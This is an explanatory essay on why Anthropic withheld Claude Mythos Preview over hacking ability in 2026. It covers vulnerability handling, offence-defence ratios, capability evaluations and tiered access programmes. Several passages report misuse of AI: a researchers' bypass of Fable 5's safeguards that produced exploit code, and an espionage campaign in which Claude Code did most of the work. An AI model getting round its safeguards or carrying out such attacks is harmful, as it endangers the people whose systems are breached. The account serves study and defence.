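# Why a frontier lab first held back an AI model over hacking, and whether attackers' advantage in software extends to other fields

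## Vulnerabilities, patches and two kinds of asymmetry

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. Criminals and intelligence services use vulnerabilities to steal data, extort money or shut systems down, while security researchers look for them to get them fixed. For decades, attackers and researchers both depended on a small supply of skilled people. AI models can now do much of this work. In April 2026 Anthropic, one of the "frontier labs" that build the most capable models, withheld its new Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities.

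People in security often say that attackers have a built-in advantage in software. Whether the same advantage exists in other fields, such as biology or forged video, depends on what it consists of. The term is often used for two different things, that attacking can take less effort than defending and that producing something can take less effort than checking it.

### One flaw, from mistake to patch

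Suppose a small company sells a component that displays photographs, and a second company builds it into appointment software that 3,000 clinics run. Each photo file can carry a caption. The programmer set aside memory for 256 characters but wrote code that copies the whole caption, however long it is. Ordinary photos cause no trouble, but a caption of 300 characters spills into neighbouring memory, which holds the address of the instruction the computer will run next. A one-line length check would have prevented this. The mistake costs the company nothing when the component ships, and nobody notices it for six years.

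A vulnerability is anything that lets someone break a system's security policy, including coding errors, bad configuration and unexpected interactions between systems. This definition comes from *Vulnerability* by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

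The finder, in this example a security researcher, feeds the component thousands of damaged photo files until one of them crashes it. She does this on her own time or her employer's. The flaw she has found is now a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. Other people may also know about it, and some of them may be criminals. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too.

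To turn a crash into a break-in, the criminal needs an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something. He has to choose the overflowing characters so that they replace the stored address with one that leads to his own instructions, hidden earlier in the caption. Any receptionist who then opens the photo gives him control of the computer. People use the word "zero-day" loosely for all of this, but TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* separates the zero-day vulnerability (the flaw), the zero-day exploit (the technique) and the zero-day attack (the use of it on a victim). Turning a flaw into an exploit used to take skilled labour. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a 2017 estimate of about three weeks on average. The criminal bears that cost and hopes to recover it from his victims. The honest finder may also write an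 exploit, to settle any argument about whether the flaw is serious.

She then reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the component. If the vendor does not reply, or if many other companies have built the component into their products, she can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Governments have begun to take on this role for flaws that AI finds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of AI models, describes a clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July 2026. It is meant to receive, verify and rank AI-assisted findings and pass them to the defenders of government systems and critical infrastructure. Everyone involved usually keeps a flaw secret under an embargo until a fix is ready. A leak becomes more likely as more parties learn of the flaw and as the embargo lasts longer.

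An analyst at the vendor has to check that the report is true. CERT/CC notes that some reports leave out details needed to reproduce the problem, and others describe a problem the vendor already knows about. Valid reports then wait in a queue, because the developers rarely have time to work on all of them at once. The vendor pays for this staff time, and a worthless report can take up as much of it as a good one.

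The next step is to write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here, the patch adds the one missing line. Testing it takes longer than writing it, because a hurried fix can break something else or, as Murphy and Stone point out, introduce a new vulnerability. The maker of the appointment software must then put the corrected component into its own product and test that, also at its own expense.

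When the vendor publishes the patch with a notice explaining it, the flaw stops being a zero-day and becomes an n-day. Clinics learn that they should update, but criminals who had never heard of the flaw also learn where to look. This begins the patch gap, which is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

Unless the software updates itself, only the clinics, which CERT/CC calls "deployers", can close that gap. Someone has to install the patch and check that the appointment book still opens. NIST's *Final Publications on Enterprise Patch Management Released* calls patching "a cost of doing business", but many businesses put it off. Only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, according to government figures that Murphy and Stone cite. They suspect that many firms have decided, not always foolishly, that patching can wait,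 because an attack seems unlikely and a firm that suffers one is rarely liable for the harm to its customers. If a criminal reaches a clinic before it installs the patch, the clinic suffers the disruption and its patients have their records exposed, though neither wrote the faulty code.

An AI model that can read and run code can take over several of these jobs, such as finding the flaw, writing the exploit, checking the report or drafting the patch. Who has access to it therefore matters a good deal. A company that runs a model on its own computers can choose its customers, block some requests and cut off a user who misbehaves. A restricted release gives the model only to chosen users, who in this field are mainly defenders. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and then run or modify the model. Its maker cannot take it back,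 and a skilled user can remove its training to refuse harmful requests. But company controls can also hinder defenders. For example, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a provider's safeguards may block legitimate defensive work, and that a defender then loses time getting an exception.

### The offence-defence balance

The term "offence-defence balance" comes from the study of war. It originally described how easily a state could capture an opponent's territory by defeating its army, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In 1998, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* expressed it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Writers on cybersecurity later adopted the idea without the reference to territory.

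Garfinkel and Dafoe quote an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defence, the balance is 3:1. It is easier to compare fields by turning the fraction over, as Garfinkel and Dafoe do:

R = D / A

D is what the defender has spent, and A is the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success. R is roughly how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. In Lynn-Jones's example that is 33 cents, which comfortably favors the defender. If R is above 1, the defender has to outspend the attacker to keep up.

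No field has a single fixed R. The ratio can change as both sides spend more, so even if $3 million overcomes $1 million, $6 million may not overcome $2 million. It also depends on who the two sides are and what the attacker wants. A gang that wants a ransom from a clinic faces a different ratio from an intelligence service that wants one particular engineer's email. Murphy and Stone raise the practical objection that reasoning with the ratio assumes a defender who notices the danger and can respond in time, and they argue that a large share of companies do neither.

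An attack-defence asymmetry is any lasting difference between attackers and defenders in cost, time or certainty. The patch gap is a difference in time, because the criminal can start working on an attack the day the patch appears, while the last clinic may not install it until months later.

### The generation-verification gap

The vendor's analyst faces a different problem in checking a pile of reports. The generation-verification gap is the difference in effort between producing something and checking it. The term comes from research on language models, where checking is usually easier. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that a model may do better at "Is Paris the capital of France?" than at "What is the capital of France?" They trained models from four families on invented facts and found that the models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they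 could produce it. But the models' checking was not always reliable. After being trained on a new answer, they gave the new one but still confirmed the old one as well.

Davidson and colleagues measure accuracy. For comparing whole fields, it is more useful to measure how much effort it takes to produce a solution and to check it. Either can take more. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli takes five seconds, but finding out whether the diet does them any good would take years.

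The two directions of asymmetry have nearly opposite consequences. When checking is easy, it can stand in for insight, because one can propose candidates, test each one and keep whatever passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that any checker can become a producer in this way, and the only remaining obstacle is the amount of searching required. (Whether some clever method can always avoid that search is, roughly, the P versus NP question in computer science.) When checking is the harder part, making production easier only adds to the backlog of unchecked work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how computing power can lower the cost of automating a task while slow feedback and a shortage of experts raise the cost of verifying the result.

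The gap and an imbalance between offence and defence can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because in both, one side has a harder task than the other. Suppose a missile costs $100,000 and the interceptor that stops it costs $1 million. R is 10, which is very bad for the defender, but checking is easy because everyone can see whether the interceptor hit. The defender would save a great deal with a cheaper interceptor but nothing with a better way of checking.

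Suppose a scientific journal's volunteer reviewers have 100 hours a week between them. A careful review takes five hours, so they can handle 20 papers. If better writing tools lead honest authors to submit 60, the reviewers will be swamped even though nobody is attacking them and there is no culprit to remove. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, makes this diagnosis of science as a whole, calling the flood of plausible but unreliable papers a "cost-ratio problem rather than merely a bad-actor problem". Bad actors are still part of the problem. Paper mills, which produce papers for sale, profit from any system in which checking a paper takes more work than writing one.

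### Four questions for any field

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) predates the current models, but it is the nearest thing to a ready-made method for comparing fields. They asked when publishing dangerous research helps attackers more than defenders, and considered, among other factors, whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to spread. They concluded that publishing a software vulnerability often favours defenders, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. They warned AI researchers against assuming that the same held for their own field. The warning applies equally to assuming that attackers' advantage in software extends to other fields. Four questions help to test the comparison.

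1. Can the attacker cheaply tell whether an attack works? A burglar with a bag of keys knows at once whether one of them turns. A saboteur who loosens a bolt on a bridge may wait years to find out. An attacker who gets quick answers can try a thousand variations and keep the best, and he is better off still if he can practise on his own copy of the target, where the defender cannot watch.

2. Must the defender cover every weakness when the attacker needs only one? This is the usual description of cybersecurity, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats it: one exploitable vulnerability is enough for the attacker, while the defender has to secure every entry point. Other targets vary. A vault may have a single door. An oil facility under threat from drones, one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, has many points worth hitting and many flight paths to each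 of them.

3. How long does a fix take to reach those at risk? A fix can exist for years without protecting many people. Shevlane and Dafoe recall a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The remedy was obvious and expensive: stop using master keys. No one could send that out overnight, as a website's owner can with a correction to the site's code. Each landlord had to decide whether to change the locks.

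4. Who pays for checking and fixing? The bill may come in money or in unpaid evenings, and it may go to someone who did not cause the problem and gains little from solving it. It may also arrive more than once. An author sets out an argument a single time, Ma observes, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning again. When the person who could fix a weakness is not the person whom it hurts, the fix can wait a long time even if it is cheap.

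## Claude Mythos Preview, and in what sense hacking came first

On 26 March 2026 the magazine Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a model it had not announced. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, describes how the news got out. The system behind Anthropic's blog made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, and close to 3,000 unpublished files had ended up where anyone could search them. Anthropic blamed "human error". (By CERT/CC's definition, which includes bad configuration, the setting was itself a vulnerability.)

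One of the files was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, larger and more capable than the Opus models that had been Anthropic's best. Anthropic had written that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected a wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond, and it planned to give Mythos first to organisations that defend software. Anthropic wrote that it was also going slowly because the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

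### The announcement of 7 April

On 7 April Anthropic formally announced the model, now named Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not go on general sale. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

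The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, explains how the company watched for misuse. Small detection programs flagged work that is almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; work that is sometimes legitimate but could do great harm, such as writing exploits; and the search for vulnerabilities, which is usually harmless. Anthropic blocked none of this work because it did not want to hinder defenders it trusted. In models for the public, it planned to block worm-building outright and exploit-writing in most cases.

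Anthropic restricted access mainly because the model could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits for many of them, usually with no human help after the first instruction. Attackers could use this ability as well as defenders. Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release "largely due to these capabilities", so it may have had other reasons too.

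Anthropic also expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted the most important software repaired before they did. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, compares the model to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find more flaws. They did, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect that defenders will eventually use language models in a similar way, to fix code before it ships. In the short term, they think attackers could gain more than defenders if labs release such models carelessly. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched, and anyone with the same model could have looked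 for them.

Anthropic also had no filter it trusted to block the dangerous uses and allow the rest. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, and planned to test new safeguards on a weaker Opus model first.

### A decision outside the formal policy

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a policy for dangerous models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which names abilities that could lead to catastrophe and commits the company to assessing and managing the risk from each. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic writes that its decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

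The assessment under the policy covers four dangers: making known chemical and biological weapons, making new ones, misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions), and the automation of research. Hacking is not one of them and has its own chapter. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the four dangers remained low. For new biological weapons, it thought this would be true even if it released the model to everyone.

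Anthropic's own rules did not require it to hold the model back, so its decision to do so is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. But its policy on catastrophic risk required no response to the most alarming ability of its most capable model, which is a large gap. Because the decision was made outside the rules, there was also no fixed test for reversing it. Anthropic would release models of this class once it judged its safeguards strong enough.

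The policy did impose one duty, to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes the company's view of the risks. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* alleges that Anthropic did this late. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, when, according to its announcement, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

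### Warnings, safeguards, withheld models and real attacks

Labs were worried about fake text long before Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It called the limited release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from the handling of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and released the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

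By 2023 biological attacks had become a prominent worry. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out such attacks on a large scale. The same month, Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing what its models could contribute to a biological attack. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. They worked on the steps of creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The labs were also tracking hacking in these years, but it was not the first danger they had warned about.

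Biology was also the first field to prompt special safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections aimed at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, including filters that check conversations as they happen and tighter security for the model's parameters. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI followed in June with its own preparations for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 policy that sets levels of dangerous ability.

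Nolan reports that OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for hacking seven months later, in February 2026, to a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had already risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could be "High". After GPT-5.3-Codex, it started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave vetted organisations more permissive models for defensive research, as described in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026). So special access for defenders existed before Mythos Preview, but unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.3-Codex was still available to ordinary customers.

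Anthropic held back Mythos Preview over hacking rather than biology partly because work on biological safeguards had started earlier. Anthropic judged that the model might save even experts substantial time on known biological weapons, but it considered its existing filters, which it had recently improved, sufficient for that risk. A filter can refuse a narrow set of questions about weapons without affecting many customers. But looking for flaws in code is part of ordinary programming, so a filter that blocked all of it would also block much useful work.

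Mythos Preview appears to be the first case since ChatGPT turned chatbots into a mass market of a leading lab withholding its best general-purpose model over a particular kind of misuse. Hacking was not the first such danger to delay a leading model, because in 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, then among the strongest language models, for almost nine months. (In March 2024 OpenAI also declined to release Voice Engine widely because of the risks of voice cloning, but that was a specialised tool.) Anthropic itself claims only that Mythos Preview was the first model for which it had published a system card without putting the model on general sale. Anthropic did have much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI was guessing at what people might do with convincing text, whereas Anthropic had a list of thousands of real flaws in software that people use every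 day. Anthropic also gave the public no version of its model, while OpenAI released a smaller GPT-2 at once.

The best evidence that hacking came before biology comes from real attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers got into only a small number of the targets, and the model sometimes reported finding login details that did not work. Still, no lab had reported anything comparable in biology. Fraud using faked media came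 much earlier than these attacks, with criminals using a cloned voice to steal money in 2019.

### Danger, marketing or scarce computing power

Some critics saw Anthropic's announcement as marketing, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how powerful it is. OpenAI had faced the same complaint over GPT-2. This time it seems to have been among the critics, judging by a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website: "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too."

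OpenAI also objected on principle. In its cybersecurity action plan, it rejects unrestricted release but also opposes confining such abilities to "a small number of selected organizations", on the grounds that a country's security depends on many defenders. This is a fair point against Glasswing as it stood in April. A firm that makes appointment software for 3,000 clinics would probably not have been on Anthropic's first list, though its customers would have been as exposed as anyone else's.

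Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check part of its account. It could not publish details of unpatched flaws, so it published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and it reveals nothing about the contents. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the report existed in April and has not changed since.

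OpenAI's conduct is better evidence that the danger was real. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to recent tests. OpenAI was giving a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. As a competitor, OpenAI had good reason to call the danger exaggerated, yet it adopted similar controls. Its quick progress also supports Anthropic's forecast that these abilities would spread. But it makes the restriction look less useful, because a rival had a model nearly as capable after only a month.

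The other suspicion was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone and was passing this off as a precaution. Anthropic's own documents offer some support for this. The leaked draft described the model as expensive to run. Its successor cost less than half as much per token, but when the successor went on sale in June, Anthropic still rationed it on subscription plans and promised to make it a standard feature again when capacity allowed.

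But a shortage does not explain why Anthropic let its partners use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. It would explain a slow or expensive launch, and Anthropic did handle the June shortage with usage limits and extra charges. Cost and danger probably both played a part, but no one outside the company can tell how much each mattered. The announcement had marketing value either way.

### Wider release, with safeguards

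Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that general release would need safeguards that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. The two statements seem inconsistent. Anthropic later wrote that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so the work must have been well advanced by 2 June.

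The public version was Claude Fable 5. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect risky requests. If a request is about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons was enough. Across all topics, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch.

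The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

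Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same, so the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change. Part of the problem was that there was no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a bypass unlocks, for how many kinds of attack, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it.

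Anthropic then widened access to the less restricted model in stages. From 21 August, business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that access is riskiest when users can instruct the model directly. Claude Security customers receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches, so they cannot prompt the model to write an exploit. Since 6 October, people who need direct access have been able to apply for one of the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

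| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

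Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, so a small software firm now has a realistic way to get access. Anthropic still chooses who gets the strongest tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI built a similar system called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that screen requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work. In an internal test of advanced hacking requests, the general model completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The gap is largely due to the general model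 refusing requests, and it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on some tests of skill.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for its next model, Astra. "Critical" is the level above "High". A model is "Critical" for hacking if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI delayed the release and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI's formal policy requires stronger safeguards at that level during development and before release, so this delay, unlike Anthropic's decision in April, followed from written rules.

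After a short delay, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

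## Why AI models became dangerous in software before other fields

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for dangerous abilities in several fields but held it back mainly over hacking. Some explanations concern how the model became so skilled. A machine can check whether an attack on software works, the model's hacking improved as its programming did, and a model can carry out a whole attack entirely by computer. Other explanations concern how people could respond. Anthropic could demonstrate the danger publicly and get the flaws repaired, and defenders had an immediate use for the same skill. Anthropic has given some of these reasons, and outsiders have inferred the rest.

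### What the tests measured

The Firefox browser provides the clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier model. In early 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws in Firefox. It scanned nearly 6,000 code files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes the browser. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity.

Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws the model had found. An exploit counted as a success only if it read and wrote a file on the target computer. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over part of the browser. Anthropic concluded that the model was far better at finding flaws than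 at exploiting them. This favoured defenders, but the company doubted that this advantage would last.

It lasted about a month. Carlini and colleagues repeated the trial with Mythos Preview, using the flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla had already fixed them all in version 148. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained some control of the processor but did not produce a working exploit. As before, the exploits would not on their own have escaped an ordinary browser's sandbox.

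In a much broader test, Carlini and colleagues regularly run Anthropic's models on about 1,000 open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code. They grade the worst crash the model can cause from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 about 100 times, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten programs. That is a low rate for 7,000 attempts, but all ten programs were fully patched, so no available update would have protected their users.

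Carlini and colleagues tested whether the model could find previously unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The total is therefore a fairer price for the search, though it also covers the other findings.

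The main outside test came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look around to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that test single skills, which no model could complete before April 2025.

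The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to it, no one was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### A machine can tell when an attack works

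In the earlier photo component example, a 300-character caption spills out of a space meant for 256. Whether this has a visible effect depends on what the neighbouring memory holds. The program may crash, or it may run for hours and then fail somewhere else, so someone who suspects a flaw like this needs a better test than waiting for a crash.

*AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool for this, built at Google. It works on programs in languages such as C and C++, which let code access memory without checking that it stays within bounds. A developer uses the tool to build a test version of the program that checks each read and write against a map of the memory the program may touch. The tool also puts forbidden zones around each block of memory. Vyukov (2013), one of the tool's makers, explains in slides that it quarantines memory the program has finished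 with, so it can catch the error if the program later tries to use that memory.

In the photo component, the 257th character of the caption would land in a forbidden zone. The test version would stop there and print the type of error and its place in the code. These checks slow the program down. Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73%, and LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, states that programs typically take twice as long to run. The delay would be annoying in everyday use but hardly matters in testing. By 2012 the tool had already found over 300 unknown bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser.

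AddressSanitizer is especially useful with language models because they make things up. A model can write a detailed, confident report about a flaw that does not exist, but it cannot supply an input that makes such a flaw trigger the detector. Carlini and colleagues write that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", and that all 112 of the bugs they sent to Mozilla proved real. People still have to decide how much each memory error matters, because a real bug need not be a security problem. Mozilla counted only 22 vulnerabilities.

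This kind of check makes searching much cheaper. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, each copy of the model works on an isolated computer that holds the program and its source code. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess and tries again. Different copies start with different files, and the files most likely to contain flaws come first. Most runs find nothing important, but they waste only computing power. If an expert had to spend an hour checking each of the thousand OpenBSD runs, the checking would take 25 working weeks and, at $100 an hour, cost five times as much as the computing.

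Automatic checks can also help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, a check uses a definition of success that everyone accepts, takes seconds, works on many answers at once and is rarely wrong. It also helps if the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. A memory-error detector does well on almost all of these criteria, and a scale like Carlini and colleagues' five levels can rank the answers.

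At least one developer trains models to hack in this way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes giving the model a program and a known bug and rewarding it for producing an input that triggers the bug. A complex program can crash in dozens of ways, so the developers give the reward only if the detector's report matches the one for the intended bug in both the type of error and its location. They decided against using a language model as the judge because it gave different verdicts on the same attempt.

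Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. So Anthropic has documented that automatic checks helped the model search for flaws, but the idea that these checks also helped train it to hack is an inference from Wei's general argument and another developer's practice.

Montenegro, an analyst at the consultancy Futurum, argues in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026) that AI learned to attack first because running an exploit shows whether it works, while no equally easy test can prove that a defence holds. A failed attack does not show that a system is safe, since another might succeed. Montenegro expects better models to widen the gap between attack and defence about as often as they narrow it.

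This is convincing for some defensive work, such as judging whether an alert on a busy network is a real intrusion, but less convincing for finding and fixing flaws. A defender looking for memory errors can use the same detector as an attacker. Anthropic also reports that automatic checks improve patches. One tool tries to trigger the original bug again, and the program's own tests show whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch that passes both may still be bad, but the checks give a model a goal to work towards.

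The published results may also make automatic checks look more important than they are. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. Other flaws are harder to check for automatically. The setting that exposed Anthropic's draft announcement in March worked as designed, so a memory-error detector would not have flagged it, even though the company wanted those files kept private.

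False alarms are a bigger worry for flaws of that kind. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic did not reveal how many false alarms the model raised before any filtering. Researchers had found that similar models catch nearly every real bug but also report plausible flaws in correct code. AddressSanitizer largely resolves this problem for memory errors. For other flaws, skilled people would still have to sort through the reports if a model raised thousands of false alarms.

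### A by-product of better programming

Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work without supervision. This is plausible because an exploit is a program, and finding a flaw mostly requires reading code closely. Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. Developers may therefore find it hard to build a model that is excellent at programming but can't hack.

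Outside measurements fit this account. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Figures from the research group METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general. Hacking and software engineering should improve at about the same pace if one underlying ability drives both, but the same would happen if developers had worked hard on both, so the match is only weak evidence.

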